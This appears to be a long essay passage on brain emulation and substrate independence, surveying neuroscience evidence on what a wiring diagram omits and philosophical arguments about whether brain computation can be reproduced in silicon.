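Communication still takes the brain a lot of energy, even though memory is kept at the synapse. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that the cortex uses 3.5 watts for communication, which includes spikes and the release of transmitter, and only 0.1 watts for computation. Both figures measure energy supplied by ATP. Cells lose roughly half of the energy in glucose when they make ATP, so we cannot subtract these figures directly from the brain's 20 watts.

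The ratio also depends on what counts as computation. Levy and Calvert mean roughly the process by which a neuron combines its inputs until it fires, which they estimate takes 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions. Counting the routing of signals between cells as computation would change the ratio. Even by Levy and Calvert's narrow definition, neurons use about 100 million times as much energy per bit as the theoretical minimum.

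### Exclusive-or in a single dendrite

A point neuron cannot compute some simple functions. The best known is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs have weights a and b and the threshold is T. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so T is above zero. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b are each at least T. Their sum is then at least 2T, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, although XOR should give 0. A network of three units can compute XOR if one computes OR, another computes AND, and the third fires when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off.

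In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that a single branch of a human neuron might be able to do the same. They used cortical tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, and recorded from the cell body and a dendrite of the same neuron at the same time. They found a previously undescribed kind of electrical spike in the dendrites, carried by calcium. It was largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger it and shrank as the input grew stronger, whereas an ordinary spike stays the same height.

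XOR requires this property. If each of two inputs is just strong enough to trigger a dendritic spike, either one alone produces a large spike, but the two together are too strong and produce a small one. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this in a computer model of the cell, with the dendritic spike set to match their recordings. They did not show a living neuron computing XOR on signals from other cells. According to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the cell body in the model still performed an OR-like operation, so a result computed in the dendrite need not be the cell's final output. The review adds that the corresponding neurons in rats lack this kind of spike, which suggests that a replica could not simply reuse neuron models built from rodent data.

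### A network that mimics one neuron

Other researchers have measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network must be to predict its output. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel found that a network with one layer for the dendritic branches and one for the cell body could predict a simulated cell's average firing rate. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London took on the harder task of predicting individual spikes to the millisecond.

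The researchers used a detailed simulation of a large neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, a pyramidal cell with long, branching dendrites and a dozen kinds of ion channel. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the dendrites, equivalent to 8,000 excitatory inputs firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory inputs firing four times a second. They then trained artificial networks to predict from the recent input whether the simulated cell would fire in the next millisecond.

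To check the method, the researchers first tried it on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which a network with one hidden unit matched well. A network with seven layers of 128 units matched the pyramidal cell well. The published version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. Based on this result, *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' centre in Jerusalem, ELSC, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 point neurons.

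The seven-layer network scored 0.991 for area under the curve. This means that if we compare a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired with one in which it did not, the network gives the first a higher probability of a spike 99.1% of the time. False alarms still outnumbered real spikes, because the cell fired only about once a second. Beniaguev and colleagues set the network to raise false alarms in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two a second. Some of these were probably near misses, since a prediction that is one millisecond early counts as false. The network also predicted the voltage in the cell body, accounting for 94.6% of its variation.

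Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units matched it equally well. An NMDA receptor passes current only if transmitter has bound to it and the voltage around it is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours have just been active. In a simulated branch with nine such synapses, activating them in order from the tip towards the cell body had a different effect from activating them in reverse. A point neuron, which treats a synapse the same wherever it sits, cannot reproduce this. A replica that had to reproduce it would need to include each synapse's position on the cell as well as its target and strength.

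### What the size of the network shows

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their seven-layer network an upper bound on the complexity of a cortical neuron, because a smaller network that they did not find might perform as well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that even their own design performed close to its best with only four layers.

The network's size also depends on how well its design suits the cell. This network has no memory, so it needs a separate weight for each input at each recent millisecond. It used 8,000 weights to match the integrate-and-fire neuron, with 100 synapses and a window of 80 ms. A program that stored the voltage from one millisecond to the next could match the neuron with 100 weights and one number for the leak.

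In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues applied this idea to the pyramidal cell. Their model has internal variables that fade at different rates, as the voltage and ion concentrations in a real cell do. It met the same standard of spike prediction with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, while the earlier network had roughly 10 million. A version that first added up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, needed about 8,000.

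That result lowers the estimate of the cell's complexity by a factor of about a thousand, but the cell is still more complex than a point neuron. Spieler and colleagues needed 10 to 20 internal variables for accurate predictions, and their model did much worse when they removed the layer that let inputs interact. Both studies copied a simulation, so neither could detect anything the simulation left out, such as lasting changes in the synapses. Since the inputs were random, the studies measure what the cell can do, which may be more than it does in a living brain.

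Recordings from living animals suggest that neurons often behave quite simply. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) modelled each neuron's probability of firing as a function of a weighted sum of other neurons' activity. Such a model cannot represent XOR, but in a recording of 1,485 neurons in the mouse hippocampus, it accounted for over 90% of a typical neuron's variability using only 214 of the others as inputs. The figure was almost the same in the mouse visual cortex, but only 62% in *C. elegans*.

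However, Lynn chose the inputs by how well they predicted the cell's activity, not by tracing synapses. Some inputs may actually receive signals from the cell, or both may respond to a shared source. The hippocampal recording was also divided into 30 ms windows, long enough to hide the order in which synapses on a branch were active. A weighted sum may therefore be enough to predict roughly when a neuron is active, even if its dendrites do something more complicated from one millisecond to the next. A direct test would have to record a living neuron's synaptic inputs and output spikes simultaneously, at a resolution of about a millisecond, and identify where each input arrives on the dendrites.

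## What a wiring diagram leaves out

A list of every synapse in a brain, with its target and strength, would omit much of what affects a neuron's firing. Some neurons pass current directly to one another through pores. Others release chemicals that drift to cells they share no synapse with. Non-neuronal cells and electric fields also influence activity, and the synapses themselves change over time. The clearest evidence that these influences matter comes from small animals, in which researchers can compare a nearly complete wiring diagram with the neurons' activity.

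### One circuit, many rhythms

Crabs and lobsters chew and filter food inside their stomachs. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons, times the stomach muscles by producing two rhythms, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. The gastric mill rhythm drives chewing and repeats every 5 to 15 seconds. The pyloric rhythm drives filtering and repeats about once a second. The pyloric cycle begins when a group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst that inhibits the others. As the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP fires, followed by a group called PY, and then the pacemakers fire again.

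The pacemakers fire together because electrical junctions join them. These are pores through which current flows directly from one cell into the next. A map of chemical synapses alone would miss these junctions. The connectome of the adult fruit fly leaves them out because they are hard to recognise in its images.

More than 30 substances act on the crustacean circuit as neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons or synapses respond. *Dopamine*, a review of the chemical's role in movement, reports that dopamine alters several of the circuit's ion channels, the strength of its synapses and even the site where spikes begin. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, researchers cut the ganglion off from the rest of the nervous system, which removed most of its natural supply of neuromodulators, and then added one of four substances. Each substance changed the mix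 of regular and irregular rhythms differently. None of these effects changes the wiring diagram. Marder (2012), in *Neuromodulation of Neuronal Circuits*, writes that neuromodulators reconfigure circuits, "often massively altering their output".

Circuits with different settings can also produce the same rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a computer model of the pyloric circuit with seven synapses and three cells, representing the pacemakers, LP and the PY group. They made five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different ion channels. Each synapse could take five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to nearly fix the receiving cell's voltage. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

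Of the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) produced a rhythm in which all 15 features, such as the length of each burst, fell within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. Across these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, had to be weak, as it is in the living animal.

The synapse strengths did not determine the rhythm by themselves. With the same seven strengths but different versions of the cells, some circuits produced the normal sequence, while others burst irregularly, fired in the wrong order or had cells that stayed silent. In a later study of 100 such models, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, changes to the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes to the cells' own ion channels. This is a problem for building a replica from electron microscope images, which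 show synapses well but ion channels hardly at all.

A replica might not need the original's exact settings, since many others also work. But the settings have to suit one another, because 98% of the combinations failed. Two circuits with the same rhythm may also respond differently to dopamine. Prinz and colleagues note that fewer settings might have passed if they had required each circuit to work under several neuromodulators.

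### Activating a worm's neurons one by one

Researchers published a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such a diagram predicts which neurons respond when another becomes active. The team engineered worms to produce two proteins. One allowed a focused beam of light to activate a single neuron, and the other glowed more brightly in any neuron whose calcium level rose, which is a sign of activity. They held each worm still for up to 40 minutes and stimulated one neuron in its head every 30 seconds.

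Measurements in 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The signal did not have to travel through a direct synapse, and the shortest route through the wiring in these pairs averaged 2.1 steps.

Randi and colleagues simulated the network to work out what the anatomy predicts. They based the strength of each connection on the wiring diagram and used gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall fit was so poor that assigning every pair the same average response would have been more accurate. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response, and some pairs with almost no predicted response showed a large one. Choosing the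 best strength and sign for every existing connection improved the fit, but it was still poor.

Some of the unpredicted signals were probably carried by neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons store in packets called dense-core vesicles. Once released, the peptides can drift to any nearby cell that has the right receptor. The researchers repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms in which this release is defective. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded in the mutants, and the anatomical model fitted them somewhat better. In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in the ordinary worms but reliably did not in the mutants.

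The neuron RID shows the effect most clearly. It has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak. When the researchers activated it, three types of neuron responded strongly although the anatomy predicted no response. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes to them take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worms whose wiring has been mapped. In the mutants, the responses were weaker or absent.

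The 53 pairs are 4% of the 1,310, so drifting chemicals may account for a small part of the mismatch. The true share is probably larger, because the test was strict and could not detect a chemical signal that acted alongside a synaptic one. But a missing response in a mutant does not prove that a peptide carried the signal, since the peptide might have kept an ordinary synapse working. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions about timing. The engineered worms were also unhealthy and crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed.

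Peptides may matter less for fast signalling in large brains. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance, so one that covers a certain distance in half a second needs 50 seconds to go ten times as far. But slower modulation is not specific to small animals, since the vertebrate retina also relies on it (Bargmann and Marder, 2013, *From the connectome to brain function*).

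Researchers can map chemical signalling as well as synapses. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft of such a map, combining the worm's anatomy with data on which cells make which peptides and receptors. The extra data need not be large, even for a human. If 1,000 yes-or-no labels per neuron were enough to record its peptides, receptors and channels, the labels for 86 billion neurons would take up about 11 terabytes, compared with roughly 510 terabytes for the wiring and connection strengths. Researchers would still have to measure separately how strongly each chemical acts and how far it spreads.

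In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, MIT doctoral student Davy Deng argues more broadly that scientists' failure to emulate the worm shows a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. Poor models could also explain the failure, but the results from RID support his view, because no choice of connection strengths could make those few fragile synapses a likely explanation for them. Deng proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

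### Glia and electric fields

Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons in the human brain. They supply neurons with energy, clear transmitter from synapses and wrap many axons in the fatty sheaths that speed up spikes. They can also affect decisions. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues placed zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming no longer moved them forward. The fish struggled for a while, then gave up. As their attempts failed, calcium built up in glial cells called astrocytes. Activating these cells artificially made the fish stop swimming, and disabling them made the fish less likely to give up.

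Glia affect learning as well. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues reported that mice with transplanted human glial cells learned several tasks faster than mice with transplanted mouse glia. Neither experiment shows that a replica would have to model each glial cell in detail. A model of the zebrafish might need only a variable that rises with each failed attempt and stops the swimming when it gets high enough. But the builders would have to know about that variable, and a map of neurons and synapses would not show it.

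The evidence on electric fields is weaker. Active neurons create small fields in the fluid around them, and these fields slightly change the voltage of neighbouring cells. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied fields of this kind to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage in the cell body by less than half a millivolt, yet neurons already firing shifted their spikes to match the fields' rhythm, especially when the fields varied slowly. In 2019 Dominique Durand's laboratory reported that slow waves of activity in slices of mouse hippocampus could cross a complete cut, which severs every axon, if the two pieces lay close together.

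No one knows how much such fields affect behaviour in an intact animal. If they matter, a detailed model could calculate them from the currents in each cell and the cells' positions, but a point-neuron model could not, because it doesn't represent where those currents flow.

### Synapses change

A wiring diagram shows the synapses at one moment, but not the rules by which they change. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found one such rule in cultured rat neurons. A synapse grew stronger if the sending cell repeatedly fired shortly before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fired shortly after. Modellers often write the strengthening as

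change = A × e^(−Δt/τ),

where Δt is the time between the two spikes. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by 0.6%, and a gap of 40 milliseconds by only 0.14%. The values of A and τ differ between types of synapse, and neuromodulators can change them.

A replica with fixed synapses might keep its old memories, but it could not form lasting new ones by changing those synapses. Henry Molaison formed hardly any new memories of facts or events after a 1953 operation removed most of his hippocampus on both sides, but he could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood. He could also learn new movements, so a replica with no plasticity at all would be worse off than he was.

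Synapses also change when nothing obvious is being learned. The review *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that their sizes fluctuate spontaneously, which makes it doubtful that a single synapse's size is a stable record of anything. Some theories therefore hold that memories are stored in the pattern of connections across a network. If they are right, a replica could tolerate errors in individual synapses as long as the pattern survived.

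### What structure does reveal

A good microscope image shows not only which neurons connect but also how large each synapse is. Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, tested whether a synapse's size indicates its strength. They placed electrodes in two connected neurons in a slice of mouse cortex, made one fire and measured the response in the other. They then filled both cells with dye, found every place where the two touched, and used an electron microscope to check which contacts were synapses and measure their size.

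The strength of the response rose in proportion to the size of the synapses. The thesis that describes this work, *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019), gives a correlation of 0.73 for ten pairs of cells, so size accounted for about half of the variation in strength (0.73² ≈ 0.53). With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

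In earlier work, Henry Markram and colleagues found that responses between neurons in rat cortex varied 20-fold but were only weakly related to the number of synapses, as *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers of cat visual cortex* recounts. Schuhknecht suggests that most earlier studies overcounted synapses because they relied on light microscopes, which can make cells that only touch look connected. The newer result is good evidence that images can be used to estimate roughly the strengths of excitatory synapses between cortical neurons, but it does not cover inhibitory synapses or the effects of neuromodulators.

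During some operations on the heart and aorta, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases. After rewarming, patients keep their long-term memories and personality largely intact, according to the review *Structural brain preservation*. Those memories therefore cannot depend on continuous firing. In principle, a replica could start from a static description of the brain, without a record of what each neuron was doing at the time.

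Cooling does not show which structures hold the memories, since synapses, ion channels, receptors and glia all survive it. But in the cold, many of the tiny spines on which hippocampal neurons receive synapses disappear, then return in the same places on rewarming. If the same happens in patients, something other than the spines must preserve their positions.

### What neuroscientists believe

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about these questions. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular details.

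They were less confident that anyone could read a memory from structure alone. Even with a snapshot that included the state of every biomolecule, only 46% agreed that this was possible in principle, and 32% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed, 47% chose recordings of changing neural activity.

The survey's respondents also considered a hypothetical animal brain, perfectly preserved with chemical fixatives and cold. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that it could in theory yield an emulation with the animal's long-term memories, given recordings from other members of the species. With recordings from the same animal, the median was 62%. For the easier task of decoding at least some memories, the median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median represents neither group well. The median respondent expected an emulation of *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse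 around 2065 and a human around 2125.

Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied, and those who did may not be typical. The median estimate for decoding memories was 30% among the memory researchers and 50% among the conference group, though the difference could be due to chance. The survey is better evidence of disagreement in the field than of which side is right.

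### Removing one detail at a time

Nobody knows which of these details a replica would need, and the answer probably depends on the ability being replicated. Glia might matter for giving up on a hopeless task but not for recognising a face. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, and collecting wiring data, molecular data and recordings from the same individuals. Researchers could then remove one kind of detail at a time from a very detailed model, as Sandberg and Bostrom propose.

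Researchers could fit a model of the worm's synapses, electrical junctions and peptides to recordings from some animals, then test its predictions for other animals and new situations. If those predictions held, they could remove the peptides from the model and see which predictions failed. The peptide-release mutants offer an independent check, because removing peptide release from the model should change its activity in the same way that the mutation changes activity in living worms.

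After each deletion, the researchers would have to refit the remaining settings. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that those settings had been tuned to work with the missing part. Some details may also compensate for each other, so that deleting one has no effect but deleting both makes the model fail. Finding these cases means testing deletions in combination, and ten kinds of detail give 10 single deletions, 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all. The results might not carry over to mammals, since most worm neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes. The experiment also requires a model that predicts the intact animal well, which nobody has yet built, even for the worm.

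## The argument that the material matters in practice

Even if researchers knew which details a replica needs, reproducing them in another material might take more energy, time or equipment than anyone has. A silicon brain would then be possible in principle, but nobody could build one. Campero and colleagues draw this distinction when they classify objections to conscious computers. They separate objections that no digital system could ever have the right structure from the weaker objections that there are serious practical obstacles to building one that does.

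Some practical obstacles are effectively absolute. Any computer can in principle find a 128-bit encryption key by trying every possible key, but at a trillion keys a second this would take about 10¹⁹ years. Others depend on prices and technology, which change. Chirimuuta distinguishes tasks that would need a computer the size of a planet from tasks that only exceed present resources, though she thinks it unhelpful to answer a practical objection with science fiction.

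### From energy to material

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued against substrate independence in four steps:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material that uses it.
3. So information processing depends on the material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

For step 1, he notes that the brain uses a large share of the body's energy, and suggests that our ancestors could feed larger brains only because they had learned to cook. For step 2, he compares ordinary processors with neuromorphic chips, which work like neurons in some respects and need much less energy for some tasks.

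Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. A letter's arrival depends on a van, and the van depends on fuel, but a different fuel would not change the letter's contents. Similarly, the relay calculator described earlier would use far more energy than the transistor one but perform the same carries. Thagard therefore concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important cases.

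The material most plausibly matters when it limits speed. An animal that needs a minute to recognise a predator recognises it too late to act. If a material uses so much energy per step that it can't work fast enough on the available supply, the ability is lost altogether.

But a replica could have a much larger energy supply than an animal. Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres lists the largest at about 946 megawatts, so half a gigawatt is expensive but feasible. A more detailed model could need far more power.

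Thagard also doubts that surgeons could replace a brain piece by piece. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik artificial heart in 1982, but artificial hearts still serve mainly as temporary replacements, partly because of immune rejection and the difficulty of powering them. A complete replica would avoid these problems, because they come from fitting a device into a living body.

### Two conditions for practical medium independence

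Chirimuuta makes the practical question more exact. She calls a system's abilities practically medium-independent if the system has a formal description that meets two conditions:

1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for all the system's abilities that researchers have observed.

An inorganic chip counts as fundamentally different from living cells. "Feasibly" means with resources that people can reasonably expect to have, excluding speculative technology. If no description meets both conditions, the system is practically medium-dependent, though Chirimuuta allows that this dependence can be a matter of degree.

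Morse code easily meets both conditions. Only the difference between short and long signals matters, so flashes, sounds or pencil marks can all carry a message. She thinks ordinary digital computers also qualify. Quantum computers probably don't, because an ordinary computer could not match their speed on certain problems.

Chirimuuta thinks that no description of the brain will both be feasible to run and account for everything the brain does. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run, but they omit the brain's chemistry and reproduce only a limited range of its abilities. A description that included the relevant molecules might account for everything, but she expects it to require far too much computation. Her opponents can accept both points and still hope for an intermediate model that summarises the chemistry without following each molecule.

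Condition 2 is also demanding. A replica that reasoned, spoke and learned normally, but whose attention never suffered from lack of sleep, would arguably fail it. The brain could therefore be medium-dependent in practice even if a machine could reproduce most of what people care about.

### Why evolution might favour processes that do not transfer

Chirimuuta expects no model in between because of how brains evolved. Neurons take a lot of energy and material to build and maintain, but larger nervous systems help animals survive. Natural selection therefore favours brains that signal more with the same resources.

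Cells use the least energy to signal when they rely on what their molecules already do. Chirimuuta cites the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that need little energy. Spikes need more, and neurons use them for messages that have to travel far or arrive at a precise time.

The more a code relies on one material's peculiarities, the fewer other materials it can work in. If the brain's material details made no difference to what it does, the brain would leave most of its signalling capacity unused. Chirimuuta thinks natural selection would have eliminated such waste. She adds that brains need not be perfectly efficient for the argument to hold, only much more efficient than a system that could be transferred to another material.

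She illustrates the saving with a forearm used for signalling. The arm conveys one bit if only two positions count, but if every angle counts, the number of signals is limited only by how finely an observer can tell the angles apart. With 64 distinguishable angles, one arm conveys 6 bits, although the observer will more often mistake one signal for another.

In *The case against medium independence* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, Chirimuuta also notes that a digital machine has to protect the physical properties that carry information from interference by its other physical properties. Many computers need fans, for instance, because heat would otherwise interfere with their circuits.

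The forearm example shows that a device can convey more when we use more of its physical range, but not that the resulting code works only with arms, since a metal lever can take the same 64 angles. The code would be hard to transfer only if it also used something that levers lack, such as the tremor of a muscle. Chirimuuta herself counts most analogue computers as practically medium-independent, because an engineer could replace a metal disc in one with a rigid plastic disc. Her argument also needs evidence that neurons rely on properties that only living cells can feasibly provide.

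### The cost of precision

Chirimuuta takes some of her evidence about efficiency from Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), which compares the power and area that analogue and digital circuits need. An analogue circuit can use physics to do arithmetic. For example, two currents flowing into the same wire add up without any further components, whereas a digital circuit needs about 240 transistors to add two 8-bit numbers.

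According to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2012), analogue computation uses less energy than digital computation at low precision and more at high precision. To gain one bit of precision, an analogue circuit has to halve its noise relative to its signal, which takes about four times as much energy if the noise comes from heat. A digital circuit gains the same precision by handling one more bit.

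Suppose that an analogue operation accurate to 4 bits costs 1 unit of energy, and that a digital operation costs 10 units per bit. The costs would then be:

| Precision | Analogue | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 | 40 |
| 6 bits | 16 | 60 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 80 |
| 10 bits | 4,096 | 100 |

With these invented costs, digital computation becomes cheaper between 7 and 8 bits. The real crossover depends on the circuit and the task.

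Sarpeshkar concludes that a mixture of analog and digital computation is most efficient, with the information spread over many wires that are each only moderately precise. Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, ½ log₂(1 + S) bits per sample, where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power, helps explain why. A single wire needs a signal 255 times as powerful as the noise to carry 4 bits per sample. Four wires with S = 3 carry one bit each, for the same total of 4 bits, but their combined signal power is only 12 times the noise power on one wire. Each extra wire also takes up space and uses energy, so beyond some number, adding more is no longer worthwhile.

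Sarpeshkar suggests that the brain probably computes in this hybrid way, and that this helps explain its low power use, which he puts at 12 watts. This supports Chirimuuta's claim that physical shortcuts save energy. But engineers can build analogue and hybrid circuits in silicon, so the comparison is not evidence that the savings require living cells.

### Programmability and mortal computation

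In 1989 the computer scientist Michael Conrad argued that programmable machines give up efficiency. Programmers have to know what each component will do regardless of what happens elsewhere in the machine, so engineers suppress most of the ways components could affect one another. If every particle in a system could interact with every other, doubling the particles would roughly quadruple the interactions. But in a machine whose components each have a fixed number of inputs, doubling the components only doubles the interactions it can use.

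Conrad also thought that programmable machines adapt less well. Changing one instruction often breaks a program, whereas changing one amino acid often alters a protein only slightly, which lets evolution improve it in small steps. In a passage Chirimuuta quotes, he says a programmable machine could replace the brain only if this flexibility were "completely irrelevant to adaptive behavior". Artificial neural networks have since weakened this part of his case, though not his point about efficiency, which doesn't depend on how a program learns. These networks run on fully programmable chips, yet they learn through many small changes to their weights, and their performance often improves gradually.

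Geoffrey Hinton described a similar trade-off in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so a trained network's weights work equally well on another machine of the same kind. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal because the knowledge survives in any stored copy if one machine breaks.

The alternative, which he calls mortal computation, would use cheap, low-power analogue hardware in which no two devices behave exactly alike. Each device would learn to use its own physical peculiarities, so its weights would be useless in any other device, and what it had learned would be lost when it broke.

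Mortal hardware would need a learning method other than backpropagation, which requires an accurate model of how each layer of a network transforms its input. Nobody would have such a model for a device whose exact physical properties are unknown. In Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, each layer instead adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data.

A mortal device could pass on its knowledge only by teaching another device to imitate its answers. Digital models can share much more. A thousand copies of one model can train on different data and then combine the changes to their weights. If the model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, a copy can send up to 2 terabytes in a single exchange, whereas a written sentence is perhaps 100 bytes.

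If brains are mortal in Hinton's sense, copying a person's synaptic strengths into a standard set of artificial neurons would not work, because the strengths suit the particular cells they developed with. The crab circuit models described earlier support this, since the same seven strengths produced different rhythms in different cells. A replica would have to include the cells' quirks or retrain the strengths to suit its own hardware. But other hardware might still be able to do what a brain does, even if brains are mortal. Hinton regards digital computation as a second route to intelligence that uses more energy but is far better for sharing knowledge.

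### A neuron's chemical sensors

The philosopher Rosa Cao objects to the argument from gradual replacement. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she argues that the brain's metabolism and its information processing are too intertwined for a device to copy one without the other. According to Chirimuuta, Cao emphasises that every neuron has a whole set of chemical sensors, and Chirimuuta sees no efficient way to reproduce them except with the original chemistry.

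Cells produce adenosine, for example, when they break down ATP for energy. It builds up in the brain while we are awake and makes us sleepy, and caffeine keeps us alert by blocking its receptors. A substitute neuron would have to detect adenosine to respond as the original did. It would also have to release adenosine, which a chip that runs on electricity would not otherwise produce. Neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes.

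Cao counts lasting changes inside a neuron as part of its output, because they alter how the neuron will respond later. A device that sent the right spikes today but did not change in the right way would therefore fail as a substitute. A working substitute would also have to keep up with its neighbours. Cao points out that simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

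A complete replica could store the level of adenosine as a number instead of producing the chemical. Whether that is feasible depends on how many such numbers it needs. If the replica tracked 100 substances for each of 86 billion neurons and updated each level 10 times a second, it would make 8.6 × 10¹³ updates a second. Doing the same for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 10¹⁷ updates a second. Both figures are far below the 10⁴³ operations per second that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for a model of every molecule. Cao's objection is therefore more serious for a device in a living brain than for a complete replica, unless storing one level per substance for each neuron or synapse turns out to be too coarse.

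Cao doubts that another medium could reproduce all of an animal's mental states in normal life. But she describes herself as agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties would matter.

### Is the brain's way the only way?

Drayson's 2025 defence of medium independence rests on her claim that to compute is to implement a formal system, so it concerns what computation is rather than the resources it requires. Williams's *Two senses of medium independence* helps to explain why the two sides often argue about different things. An abstract description can specify a mathematical object, as the rules of chess do, or it can describe a physical thing with some details left out, as a map does. Drayson has mathematical objects in mind, whereas Chirimuuta regards neuroscientists' models as more like maps.

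*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, adds that nobody has ruled out that the brain computes partly with neurotransmitters. If it does, and their chemistry matters, then at least one of three common assumptions is wrong: that all cognitive operations are computations, that the brain literally performs the computations mathematicians define, or that no computation depends on a particular material. Drayson could keep her definition by accepting that some cognition is not computation, but her defence would then give no reason to think that a computer could reproduce that part of cognition.

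Even if the brain implements a formal system, Drayson's argument does not show that anyone could run that system in another medium in practice, so Drayson and Chirimuuta could both be right.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini challenge the inference that a computation depends on the brain's material because that material performs it efficiently. Natural selection may have produced an efficient way to perform a computation that other materials can perform with a different efficiency. Muscles, for example, evolved under tight limits on energy and depend on particular proteins, but hydraulic and electric motors can lift things too. Chirimuuta could answer that a motor does not grow stronger with use, and that her second condition covers all of a system's abilities. The disagreement is then partly about how many of the brain's abilities a replica must have.

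Anderson and Piccinini also argue that many of the properties a computer does not compute with still support the computation, so they are not wasted. They suggest that much of the brain plays a similar supporting role. Just as computers use energy to run fans, mammals use a large share of their energy to keep their temperature nearly constant, which gives the brain stable conditions.

### Noise and redundancy

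A brain that relied on every molecular detail would be fragile. Many synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, and cells replace most of their proteins within weeks, yet some memories last for decades. Groups of neurons can compensate for unreliable single cells because independent errors mostly cancel.

In 2010 Lamont Tang, Eve Marder and colleagues tested how temperature, which changes the speed of every chemical reaction in a cell, affects a circuit that controls a crab's stomach. Between 7 and 23 °C, the circuit's pyloric rhythm became about four times as fast, but the neurons kept firing at nearly the same points in the cycle. A description of where in the cycle each neuron fires can therefore remain accurate while the speeds of the underlying reactions change considerably.

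Chirimuuta made a related point in a 2018 passage that Cao quotes. She wrote that living material can be crucial to the brain's functions even if those functions are multiply realised, because organisms keep their functions steady despite constant disturbance. She compared the stable patterns to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while air moves through it. She and Cao may disagree about how likely such intermediate descriptions are to exist, but a replica on feasible hardware would probably need one.

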